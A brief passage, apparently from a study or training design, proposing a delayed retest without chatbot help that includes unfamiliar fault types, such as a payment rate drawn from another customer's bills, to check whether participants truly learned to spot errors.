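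Finally, participants should take the test again some weeks later, with new cases and without any chatbot or training material. Some of the new cases should contain a kind of fault that participants have not been shown, such as a payment rate calculated from another customer's bills, because someone who has only learned to look for closed loans will miss it.
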